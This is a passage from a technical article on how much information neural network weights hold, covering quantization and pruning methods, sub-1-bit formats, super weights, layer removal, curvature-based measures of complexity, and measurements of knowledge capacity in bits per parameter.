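2. The sum of x_1 × x_2 is 4 + 2 = 6 and the sum of x_2² is 4 + 4 = 8, so the second weight rises by 0.04 × 6/8 = 0.03, to 0.26.
3. The second weight then goes from 0.26 to 0.3.

| Weights | Output for (2, 2) | Output for (1, 2) | Total squared error |
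|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.34 and 0.23 | 1.14 | 0.80 | – |
| Plain rounding: 0.3 and 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.0296 |
| GPTQ: 0.3 and 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.0136 |
| Best possible: 0.4 and 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.0036 |

GPTQ moves the second weight further from its original value than plain rounding does, but it cuts the output error by more than half. It still doesn't find the best pair, 0.4 and 0.2, which it would have found by rounding the second weight first. Rounding that weight from 0.23 to 0.2 would have raised the first weight by 0.03 × 6/5 = 0.036, to 0.376, which rounds to 0.4.

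An older method, Optimal Brain Quantization, rounds the weight with the smallest error next, so it would have started with the second weight here. GPTQ uses the same fixed order for every unit in a layer, which lets them all share one H⁻¹. Frantar and colleagues found that the fixed order loses little accuracy in large layers. The shared H⁻¹ makes the method fast enough to round a model with 175 billion parameters in about four hours on one GPU.

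AWQ (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the rounding error in weights that multiply large activations, because large activations magnify that error. It multiplies those weights by a factor before rounding and divides the matching input by the same factor, so the scaling itself does not change the output. With a Δ of 0.1 and a factor of 2, a weight of 0.14 becomes 0.28 and rounds to 0.3, equivalent to an original weight of 0.15. Without the factor, it would round to 0.1. This works as long as the enlarged weights do not raise the largest value in their group, which would also raise Δ.

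### Pruning without retraining

SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) applies the same correction when it deletes a weight, which amounts to rounding the weight to zero. It deletes the weights with the smallest w_i² / (H⁻¹)_ii, which is the squared output error left after the correction. In the two-weight example, this error is 0.058 for the first weight and 0.042 for the second, so SparseGPT deletes the second and raises the first from 0.34 to 0.616. Without the correction, the squared error would have been 0.42, ten times as large.

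Wanda, by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), multiplies the absolute value of each weight by the typical size of its input, deletes the weights with the lowest scores within each unit, and leaves the rest unchanged. A weight of 0.1 with an input of size 5 scores 0.5, so it is kept ahead of a weight of 0.3 with an input of size 1. Magnitude pruning, which uses only the size of the weights, would delete the 0.1 first. In the original experiments, Wanda did about as well as SparseGPT with much less computation.

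### What survives at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found no significant loss between 16 bits and 6 to 8 bits, even with plain rounding, so methods differ only at lower bit depths. OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters that Meta released in 2022, has a perplexity of 8.34 at 16 bits. Frantar and colleagues measured 10.54 after plain rounding to 4 bits, worse than the 10.13 of a full-precision OPT model with 13 billion parameters, while GPTQ reached 8.37. At 3 bits, plain rounding raised the perplexity to about 7,300, while GPTQ reached 8.68.

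*Robust Ultra Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization via Stable Diagonal Curvature Estimate* (2026) gives a newer comparison for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The last column shows the average score on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, where random guessing would score about 35%.

| Bits | Method | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | 7.22 | 67.8% |
| 4 | Plain rounding | 7.89 | 66.6% |
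| 4 | AWQ | 7.53 | 67.1% |
| 4 | GPTQ | 7.48 | 65.6% |
| 3 | Plain rounding | 11.02 | 59.7% |
| 3 | AWQ | 8.90 | 63.1% |
| 3 | GPTQ | 8.33 | 40.4% |

At 4 bits, all three methods stay within about two points of the original accuracy. At 3 bits, GPTQ has the best perplexity but by far the worst accuracy. It scores 40% on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, where random guessing would score 50%, so the model probably tends to give one answer regardless of the question. GPTQ uses a small sample of text to estimate the correlations between inputs, and it may have preserved the model's behavior on similar text but not elsewhere.

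Companies also mix bit depths within a model. According to *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026), Apple's on-device model uses 2 bits for some weights and 4 for others. It matches the uncompressed version at an average of 3.7 bits per weight and shows no significant loss at 3.5.

Results at 2 bits vary widely between models. GPTQ with groups of 128 weights raised OPT-175B's perplexity only from 8.34 to 9.58. *LittleBit* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same method and group size raised Llama 3 8B's perplexity from 6.10 to about 1,500. Llama 3 8B is much smaller, and it was trained on more than a thousand tokens per weight, compared with only about one for OPT-175B, so each OPT weight may have held less information to lose.

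Pruning does more damage than rounding. The pruning methods SparseGPT and Wanda can delete about half of a large model's weights with little change in perplexity, but losses grow quickly beyond that. Singh and colleagues cite a comparison by Zhou and colleagues (2025) of six models with 0.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, in which rounding to 4 bits reduced accuracy by at most 5.6% and deleting 75% of the weights reduced it by up to 48%. The pruned models would be no smaller than the rounded ones if the surviving weights kept their 16 bits, because those weights would take up 4 bits per original weight and recording their positions would take up to 0.8 bits more.

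So in these models, dropping the last 12 bits of every weight does less harm than dropping three quarters of the weights. AlexNet kept its accuracy with 11% of its weights, but its layers were oversized and it was retrained for 173 hours.

### Formats below one bit per weight

A weight that the file stores individually takes at least one bit, so smaller formats have to describe many weights together. One approach is to prune a binary network, but the file must then record which weights remain. *BTC-LLM* (2025) calculates the size of a format that keeps two of every four binary weights. For each group of four, the signs take 2 bits, and recording which of the six possible pairs remains takes another 3. The format therefore uses 1.25 bits per weight, compared with 0.5 for the signs alone. Scaling factors can add more. Samsung Research's *NanoQuant* reports that existing post-training methods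 with nominal 1-bit weights actually use 2 to 3 bits per weight.

LittleBit instead replaces each weight matrix with the product of two long, thin matrices whose entries are all −1 or +1. It also stores 16-bit scales for the rows, the columns and the dimension that the two factors share. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, two factors of 4,096 by 192 contain 1.6 million signs in total. That is 0.094 bits per original weight, and the scales bring the total to about 0.1. The format can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible matrices, so it works only if the trained weights are regular enough.

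The factors also need training, so Lee and colleagues train them on a small amount of text to imitate the original model's outputs and internal activations. *LittleBit-2*, which Lee and Kim presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, gives this training a better starting point. It rotates the two factors before taking their signs, which leaves the factors' product unchanged but moves entries away from zero, where a slight change would flip the sign. The table gives perplexities.

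| Bits per weight | Llama 2 7B, LittleBit | Llama 3 8B, LittleBit | Llama 3 8B, LittleBit-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.47 | 6.10 | 6.10 |
| 1 | 9.08 | 16.30 | 11.53 |
| 0.55 | 10.47 | 18.47 | 14.01 |
| 0.1 | 15.92 | 26.11 | 23.74 |

Even the 0.1-bit models predict far better than a collapsed model, but they are poor substitutes for the originals. Llama 3 8B averages 70.2% on seven multiple-choice benchmarks at 16 bits and 44.4% with LittleBit at 0.55 bits. Random guessing would score about 36%, so the compressed model has lost three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Its loss per token also rose by 1.1 nats, about three times the increase that Xu and colleagues accepted when they reduced Llama 2 7B to 2-bit weights and activations.

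### Which bit depth is best at a fixed total size

A model with 30 billion weights at 8 bits takes up the same 30 GB as one with 60 billion weights at 4 bits. To find out which is more accurate, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer ran more than 35,000 experiments on five model families with 19 million to 176 billion parameters, at bit depths from 3 to 16. For a given total number of bits, accuracy rose steadily as the bit depth fell from 16 to 4, then dropped at 3. The only exception was the largest BLOOM model, which did slightly better at 3 bits, though not significantly.

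Halving the bit depth lets twice as many weights fit in the same amount of memory. Down to 4 bits, the extra weights improved the model more than the rounding harmed it. At 3 bits, the harm from rounding was greater than the benefit of the extra weights, and the largest Pythia and OPT models performed close to random guessing.

The optimum depends partly on the method. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer used only rounding schemes that need no sample of text, and they expected methods like GPTQ to do better below 4 bits. A small test in their paper supports this. With groups of 64 weights, 2-bit GPTQ reached a perplexity of 9.18, compared with 9.99 for 3-bit rounding. Repeating the main study with GPTQ would have taken about 5,120 GPU-days for the two largest models alone.

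Later work has moved the optimum in both directions. Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Not All Bits Are Equal*, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that reason at length before answering. Their memory budget covers both the weights and the cache, the temporary numbers a model keeps about the text so far. For a 4-bit model with 4 billion parameters, the weights take up 2.5 GB and the cache for a 32,000-token answer takes up 4.4 GB.

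On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 4 bits was still the best choice at most memory budgets. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 8 or 16 bits did better. The model with 8 billion weights at 8 bits (8.9 GB) consistently beat the one with 14 billion weights at 4 bits (9.3 GB). Kim and colleagues suggest that a model's knowledge depends on how many weights it has, while long calculations depend on the precision of those weights. Small rounding errors may also add up over thousands of steps, which would not have shown up in the short multiple-choice tests of 2022. Since Kim and colleagues tested only 4, 8 and 16 bits, they could not tell whether fewer than 4 bits would be better for knowledge.

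The best bit depth is lower for models that train with low-bit weights. In the equal-memory experiment by Maskey and colleagues, the 1-bit model beat the 4-bit model on nine of twelve benchmarks. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) finds that the best bit depth at a fixed memory size falls as the training budget grows. This makes sense if a larger number of low-bit weights needs more training to outperform a smaller number of high-bit weights.

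Four bits remains a good default for rounding a finished model's weights, but it is not a fixed property of neural networks. With one rounding method, on one set of tasks, rounding below 4 bits hurt performance more than using the saved memory for additional weights improved it.

### Damage that average scores hide

The 3-bit GPTQ result for Llama-3.1-8B shows that a model can keep a good perplexity while losing most of its accuracy on benchmarks. For this reason, LLM-KICK (Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) tests compressed models on knowledge-heavy tasks. Its main result, as Singh and colleagues summarize it, is that models with almost unchanged perplexity can lose a substantial part of their ability on such tasks. The clearest cases involved pruning, which reduced performance on knowledge-heavy tasks even when only 25 to 30% of the weights were removed. Models with half of their weights removed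 could still summarize a text or find an answer in it.

A similar pattern appears under much stronger compression. In *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) converted a model with 4 billion parameters to ternary weights without retraining it. They gave a small share of important weights a second ternary value, for an average of 1.64 bits per weight. The last column of the table shows the share of the original model's advantage over guessing that remains after compression. Guessing here means the better of choosing at random and always giving the most common answer.

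| Benchmark | 16 bits | 1.64 bits | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions about a supplied passage) | 84.7% | 81.4% | 85% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 59.5% | 52.9% | 81% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 78.9% | 62.4% | 69% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.5% | 51.0% | 60% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 54.0% | 38.6% | 44% |

Compression reduces performance least on tasks that supply the facts or require only common sense. These results come from a single conversion, and the harder tasks may also lose more performance because they are harder.

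Singh and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations in a study from October 2026. They tested 27 models from 13 families, with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, each at several bit depths. The models had to write three sentences using a given rare English word, such as "gasconade" or "recondite", and in a separate task define the word in one sentence. The study used 429 such words. A program checked each of the 98,409 definitions against a list of synonyms, and two language models also graded them all to check the program.

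In the standard version of the 4-bit format, models with at least a billion parameters lost almost nothing. At about 2.6 bits, most models above 3 billion parameters still lost little, but small models could no longer define many words correctly. Granite-4.0-H-1B, an IBM model with a billion parameters, included the requested word 91% of the time at 16 bits and 89% at 2.6 bits, but its share of correct definitions fell from 84% to 48%. At 16 bits it correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. At 2.6 bits it wrote that the word was not official English, yet used it in the sentence "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

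Including a word in a sentence is easier than defining it, since the prompt supplies the word and the program does not check whether the sentence makes sense. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the definition task with 100 common words. The 2.6-bit Granite model lost 12% of its correct definitions for common words, which could be chance, and 44% for rare ones. Of the rare words that Granite defined correctly at 16 bits, the 2.6-bit model failed to define 57% of the rarest third and 37% of the least rare third. All these comparisons use the same task, so task difficulty alone cannot explain the larger losses for rarer words.

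Rarity does not always predict what a model loses in compression. Singh and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues (2026) in which three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters lost more accuracy on questions about popular people and things than on questions about obscure ones. Wu and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views rather than word frequency. Models of that size also kept their rare words in the October study.

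Perplexity rose when compression damaged definitions, but the size of the rise did not show how many definitions a model had lost. At 2.6 bits, perplexity rose by 48% for the Granite model and by 45% for Qwen2.5-7B, which lost only 4% of its definitions. Across nine 2.6-bit files of eight models, a larger rise in perplexity usually went with a larger loss of definitions, so perplexity is useful for ranking damage. But it is an average over all the words in ordinary text, and rare words contribute little to it.

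Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. Hua and colleagues (2026), cited by Singh and colleagues, found that up to 21% of a quantized model's answers flipped between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same.

Some losses come from the particular file rather than the bit depth. Two providers published 2.6-bit versions of Llama-3.2-1B; one version lost 61% of its definitions and the other lost 44%. The 2.6-bit files of three other models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, produced almost nothing usable, although larger and smaller models remained usable in the same format.

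### What a tolerance curve measures

A tolerance curve plots a model's score against its bit depth. If a model with N weights keeps some behavior at b bits per weight, then b × N bits are enough for that behavior. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's scores on the eight benchmarks barely change when its weights go from 16 bits to 4, so the model needs at most about 32 billion bits, or 4 GB, to score about as well.

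A model may need far fewer bits than a given compression method requires, since a better method can preserve the same behavior with fewer. Llama 3 8B is useless after GPTQ rounds its weights to 2 bits, with a perplexity of about 1,500, but LittleBit-2 brings the same model to a perplexity of 11.5 with 1 bit per weight. The failure at 2 bits therefore shows only that GPTQ could not find a good 2-bit version, not that the model needed more than 2 bits per weight.

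The limit also applies only to the behavior that the test covers. At 2.6 bits per weight, the Granite model still includes rare words in sentences but has lost nearly half of the definitions. Only a test of everything the model has learned could limit the total information it contains, and even that would not measure its capacity if training had left part of the network unused. Experiments that fill a model with as many invented facts as it can hold come closer to measuring capacity. In those experiments, 8 bits per weight are enough to preserve the facts, but 4 bits are not.

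Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found that 4 bits per parameter suffice for many tasks at every model size they tested. This supports only a linear upper limit of about 4N bits for a model with N parameters, and the information that the models actually use could grow more slowly. Even if the required bit depth fell steadily with size, that would not establish slower growth, because all the models were evaluated on the same tests and the larger ones may have had more capacity than the tests required.

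## How unevenly importance is spread across weights

The compressed AlexNet's 0.9 bits per weight is an average, and its layers differed widely. The average would be the same whether every weight held that much or a few held nearly everything. To see how weights differ, researchers have predicted, deleted or changed particular ones and measured the damage. The damage varies enormously from weight to weight, but it is a poor guide to how much information a weight holds.

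### Predicting most weights from a few

A unit in the first layer of an image classifier has one weight per pixel, and neighboring pixels usually end up with similar weights. Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, used this similarity to train networks without learning most of the weights. For each unit, they learned only the weights at a few randomly chosen pixels. A fixed formula filled in the rest by combining the learned weights, with the nearest ones counting most. For example, if the learned weights at the two ends of a row of five pixels were 0.2 and 0.6, simple interpolation would fill in 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

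They tested the method on handwritten digits, speech and small photographs. In the best case, the formula could predict more than 95% of a network's weights without any drop in accuracy. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 that learned only a quarter of its weights did almost as well as the original.

The 95% reduction applies only to the number of weights that training updates. In deeper layers the units have no spatial order, so Denil and colleagues built the formula from how strongly the units' outputs vary together on the training data. The second layer of their digit network connects 500 units to 500 others and has 250,000 weights. Training 5% of them would leave only 12,500 to learn. But the layer splits its units into ten groups, and each group needs its own 500-by-25 table of fixed coefficients, so the ten tables hold 125,000 numbers. Because these coefficients are computed from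 the data, they have to be stored too, and the stored layer would shrink by less than half.

In the first layer, the coefficients depend only on the distance between pixels, not on the data, so the redundancy there is real. Doubling the image resolution would quadruple the number of first-layer weights, but a smooth filter would need about as many learned weights as before, so information per weight would fall as the layer grew. This argument does not cover adding units or layers, which is how designers usually enlarge networks. *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) treats the result as evidence of substantial redundancy, but notes that the predictors depend on the task and have no general guarantee.

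### Single weights that a language model cannot lose

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting one particular weight to zero ruins Llama-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Guessing would score about 29% on the seven tasks averaged here.

| Change to Llama-7B | Mean accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
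| Delete the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Delete 7,000 other very large weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Delete the super weight, restore the activation it causes | 50.1% | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 weights were larger than the super weight, so size does not explain its role. It sits in an early layer and multiplies an already large activation, producing a huge one. Skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, carry this huge activation through all later layers. Without the super weight, the model's predictions shift toward common function words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with 81% probability. With the super weight removed, the most likely word is "the", at 9%.

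Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model they examined. Llama-7B has one and Llama-30B has three, so they add only a few numbers' worth of information to a model of any size.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) report a replication in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They deleted the published super weights in five models, and all five collapsed. The perplexity of OLMo-1B, for example, rose from 13 to about 48,000. Deleting two weights in each of five other models had no effect, and they concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. But they chose the largest weights in those models, whereas Yu and colleagues had located super weights by tracing activation spikes, so the test could have missed super weights that were there.

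They also tried to teach OLMo-1B science questions by training only its most prominent weights, the ones that do the most damage when deleted. They trained from 100 to 8,192 of these weights, and accuracy fell from 61% to the 25% expected from guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of layer instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%, although they ran this control only once.

### Massive activations and what they contain

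*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already studied the huge activations that super weights cause. At a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations, of which at most four are massive. The largest is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2. Setting the four to zero made the perplexity too large to compute and cut average accuracy from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average over other texts changed almost nothing, with accuracy at 68.94% instead of 68.95%. The massive activations are therefore constants that the model needs but that contain almost no information about the input text.

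Sun and colleagues had run this test on only two models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated it on many more and found that the damage from zeroing depends on the model. The table gives perplexities on Wikipedia text for five of them.

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
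| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear sign that separates the models that collapse from those that don't. The finding that massive activations barely change with the input has held up better than the finding that models collapse without them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B the massive activation emerges at one layer and then keeps almost the same size and direction, whatever the input.

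### Dropping whole layers

Skip connections also make it possible to remove entire layers, because the next layer can take the missing layer's input directly. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, did this with models of 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They found the block of layers whose output differed least from its input, deleted it, and repaired the mismatch with a little further training on web text. The best blocks to delete were usually deep in the network, just before the final layer.

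Scores on MMLU's exam questions stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came after removing about half the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. For Llama 2 70B, this would suggest that half of the layers contain nothing needed to answer MMLU questions.

But the loss on ordinary text rose steadily from the start, and any amount of pruning lowered scores on HellaSwag and on GSM8K's mathematics problems. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers store most of the knowledge while the deeper ones are needed for reasoning.

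Later experiments support the part about reasoning. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) removed layers from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. The model's MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on 30 AIME problems was close to zero once 10% of the layers were gone. With two or three layers missing, letting the model reason at greater length no longer helped much. Further training on 10,000 worked examples recovered only part of the loss.

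Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, gave their pruned models a better chance to recover by training all the remaining weights on GSM8K answers that the original model had written. Pruning cut the GSM8K score of Llama 3.1 8B from 79.3% to 0.9%, and the training raised it only to 51.5%. Qwen 2.5 7B recovered to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning. Deleting a single middle layer from Llama could make it fail even at simple arithmetic like (7 + 5) − 6.

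Part of the initial collapse happens because a layer suddenly receives inputs unlike those it had in training. The scores after retraining are therefore better evidence of what the missing layers contributed. They show that the layers contributed a great deal to reasoning, but they don't measure that contribution in bits.

### Weights that only look unimportant

Small weights also look dispensable when models are tested on easy tasks. *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) describes experiments that delete the smallest weights of pretrained language models in one step, then compare the pruned models with the originals on tasks of graded difficulty. The deletion hurt performance more on harder tasks, and further training did not repair the damage.

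Another problem is that the rest of the network can compensate for a missing part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often changes its output to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which might have trained them to work with parts missing. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they removed single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

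Testing attention heads by deleting them one at a time is misleading when they can compensate for each other. If either of two heads can do a job, deleting just one has little effect, so neither seems to matter, but deleting both removes the ability.

### Importance and information

A weight's importance is how much removing it damages the network. Its information is the number of bits needed to specify it precisely enough for the network to work. Either can be high while the other is low.

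A classifier might end by multiplying a score by one weight w and answering yes if the result is positive. Setting w to zero makes it always answer no, so no weight in the network is more important. But w = 0.2 and w = 3.7 give the same answers, so only the sign has to be right, which takes one bit to store. That bit need not come from the data, because a designer could fix w at +1 before training and let the earlier weights adapt.

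The opposite case is a perceptron with a million weights that has memorized 1.5 million random yes-or-no labels, which is below its limit of two per weight. Each weight contributes about a thousandth of the typical size of the weighted sum. If every sum is at least 1% of that size away from the threshold, deleting any one weight changes no labels, even though the weights together store 1.5 million bits.

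Weights that can each be deleted without effect may also store almost no information together. Suppose that a unit needs a total input of at least 0.5 and gets it from a million connections, each contributing a millionth. As in the perceptron, deleting one connection has no effect, but deleting all of them makes the unit fail. The connections store only the fact that their sum is large enough. Deleting single weights gives the same result in both networks, although the perceptron holds over a million times as much information.

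For one weight at a time, the saliency formula of Le Cun and colleagues, s = h × u² / 2, links importance to information. Changing the weight u by a small amount δ, instead of deleting it, raises the loss by h × δ² / 2, where h is again the curvature. If this weight may add at most ε to the loss, the largest permitted error is δ = √(2ε/h). Recording a value between −u and u to within δ takes u/δ different settings, so the number of bits is

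log2(u/δ) = ½ × log2(s/ε)

The information grows only with the logarithm of the importance:

| Damage from deletion, relative to the permitted error | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 6.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |

Deleting Llama-7B's super weight raises the loss by about 5.4 nats per token. With a permitted error of 0.001 nats, the formula gives about six bits for this weight. This figure is rough because the quadratic approximation is unreliable for such a large change. A test by Yu and colleagues also suggests that the exact value matters little. When they multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3, accuracy was slightly better at some factor above 1 than at the trained value.

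### Counting directions instead of weights

The formula treats each weight separately, which goes wrong when weights can trade off against each other. Suppose that the loss depends on two weights a and b as

L = 50 × (a + b − 1)²

and training has reached a = b = 0.5. Deleting either weight raises the loss by 12.5, so both look important. But a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 work just as well, since only the sum matters. The two weights hold one number between them, and counting them separately gives twice the true information.

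The Hessian, the table of all the curvatures h_ij, shows this. Here all four entries are 100. Raising both weights equally gives a curvature of 200, and raising one while lowering the other by the same amount gives zero. These two curvatures are the Hessian's eigenvalues. In general, a network with N weights has N eigenvalues, each the curvature along one combination of weights, and combinations with eigenvalues close to zero can change with little effect on the loss.

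Effective dimension turns the eigenvalues into a single count. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, define it as

N_eff = sum over all eigenvalues λ of λ / (λ + z)

where z is a constant that sets how much curvature a direction must have to count. A direction much steeper than z adds almost 1, and one much flatter adds almost 0. If five weights have eigenvalues of 200, 20, 1, 0.01 and 0, the effective dimension at z = 1 is about 2.5. At z = 10 it falls to 1.7, so the figure means little without its z. In trained networks it is typically far below the number of parameters, though researchers disagree about whether it falls as networks grow.

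Effective dimension counts the directions that the data constrain but does not measure how tightly each one is constrained. Directions with eigenvalues of 200 and 2 million both count as 1, although the steeper one needs about 6.6 more bits for the same loss.

### The local learning coefficient

Curvature also fails to measure a weight's importance where the loss near its minimum is not shaped like a parabola. If the loss depends on a weight w as w⁴, its curvature at w = 0 is zero, even though moving w far enough from zero raises the loss.

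The local learning coefficient, also written λ, covers such cases by measuring volume. It describes how quickly the set of acceptable weight settings around a solution shrinks as the permitted increase in loss, ε, gets smaller. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the volume of this set is proportional to ε^λ. Reducing ε sixteenfold has these effects on a single weight:

| Loss near the solution | Acceptable range | Extra bits | λ |
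|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 4 times narrower | 2 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2 times narrower | 1 | 1/4 |
| Does not depend on w | Unchanged | 0 | 0 |

For d weights that all have ordinary curvature, λ is d/2. Redundancy makes it smaller.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects this coefficient to description length. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that gives the shortest two-part message, which first describes the model and then encodes the data using the model's predictions. Describing the model more precisely shortens the second part but lengthens the first. With n pieces of data, the total is shortest when the description is precise enough to keep the added loss to about 1/n. Urdshals and colleagues prove that the message is then about λ × log2(n) bits longer than it would be if the true source of the data were known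 in advance. The proof assumes that the pieces of data are independent and that the model can match their source exactly.

With a million pieces of data, log2(n) is about 20. A network with a million weights of ordinary curvature has λ = 500,000, so describing it takes 10 million bits, or 10 per weight. If redundancy lowered λ to 50,000, one bit per weight would be enough. By a less formal argument, they also estimate the bit depth at which rounding raises the loss by ε as

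bits per weight ≈ (λ / d) × log2(1/ε)

For capacity to grow in proportion to the number of weights d, λ would therefore have to grow in proportion to d too.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the link on Pythia, a family of language models with public copies from many stages of training. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each copy, they rounded the weights to a set of evenly spaced values and found the smallest set that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5 nats. Separately, they estimated λ by moving the weights randomly near the trained solution and measuring how much the loss rose on average. As training went on, λ increased and the models needed more values. Within each model, the relation between λ and the number of values needed was close to a straight line over much of training. The line explained at least 98% of the variation after they excluded some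 copies.

This supports the idea that a network becomes harder to compress as it learns more, but three things weaken it as a test of the formula. Both quantities rise with training, so each would correlate with anything else that rises with training, and plotting the number of values against training time gave similar curves. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the fits used the number of values itself. The permitted increase in loss was also large, equivalent to a 65% increase in perplexity.

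The experiment also does not establish how λ grows with model size, because the estimates depend on settings such as the step size of the random walk, which Urdshals and colleagues made more than 300 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. They warn that the estimates may be systematically wrong, so a trend in λ / d across the model family could come from the settings.

### Error bounds from compressed size

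Description length also limits how far a network's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. Take one network, chosen before anyone sees the data. The probability that its error rate on n training examples is lower than its true error rate by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). A file of k bits can describe at most 2^k networks. Adding up the probabilities for all of them shows that, except with probability p, the gap is at most

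t = √((k × ln 2 + ln(1/p)) / 2n)

Fewer bits therefore give a stronger guarantee, regardless of how many weights the network had before compression. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) built on this idea in *Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach*.

The guarantee is hard to obtain in practice. Deep Compression shrank the digit classifier LeNet-5 to 44 kB, or about 352,000 bits. With 60,000 training images, the bound on the gap is about 1.4, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The training labels take up at most 200,000 bits, so the file is large enough to contain all of them, and its size alone does not rule out memorization. To guarantee a gap of at most ten percentage points, the file would have to be about 1,700 bits (0.2 kB) or smaller.

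Such a bound also covers only the compressed network. The original may behave differently on new data, as ResNet-50 and its compressed versions did on the rare and ambiguous images that Hooker and colleagues identified.

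## Measuring how many bits a model has stored

Researchers count learned bits directly by training networks on invented data whose information content they know exactly, because the size of a compressed file does not show how many of its bits came from the training data. If each fact is random, a network cannot infer it from the others, so any ability to predict it must come from information stored in the weights.

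### From loss to bits

Suppose we train a language model on biographies of invented people, each born in a random month. If the model has learned nothing about a person's birth month, it can do no better than give each month a probability of 1/12, for a loss of −ln(1/12) = 2.48 nats. One nat is 1.44 bits, so this is 3.58 bits, the information in a choice among twelve equally likely months. The drop in this loss during training measures how much the model has learned about the birth month.

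| Probability of the right month | Loss in nats | Loss in bits | Bits learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 2.48 | 3.58 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.58 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.64 | −3.06 |

The last row is a model that confidently expects the wrong month. It predicts worse than a guess, so its count is negative.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, extended this count to whole biographies. Each invented person has a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender, drawn at random from lists of known length. Together they contain 47.6 bits. The person's name is one of 160 million possible names, or 27.3 bits. For K people and N parameters,

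bits per parameter = K × (27.3 − name loss + 47.6 − attribute loss) / N

where both losses are in bits per person. The loss on ordinary words such as "was born on" does not count. Even a perfect model has some name loss, because it can learn which names occur but not whose biography comes next.

If a model with 25 million parameters has a name loss of 14.2 nats (20.5 bits) and an attribute loss of 3 nats (4.3 bits) on a million people, it has learned 6.8 bits about each name and 43.3 bits about each person's attributes. That is 50 million bits in total, or two per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, apart from small terms, the weights must contain at least as many bits as this formula gives.

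### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers of the GPT-2 design with 1 million to 500 million parameters. The datasets described 10,000 to 10 million people, and each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, usually in different wording. At every model size, the best result was at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. Models whose data contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter learned nearly all of it.

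These limits are tight enough to test whether capacity grows linearly with N. If capacity grew as a power of N, a rise from 2 to 2.3 bits per parameter over a 500-fold range would correspond to an exponent of 1.02, and a fall from 2.3 to 2 would correspond to 0.98. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped at 500 million parameters because of the compute required. One large run, with 10 million people, took eight and a half days on 64 GPUs.

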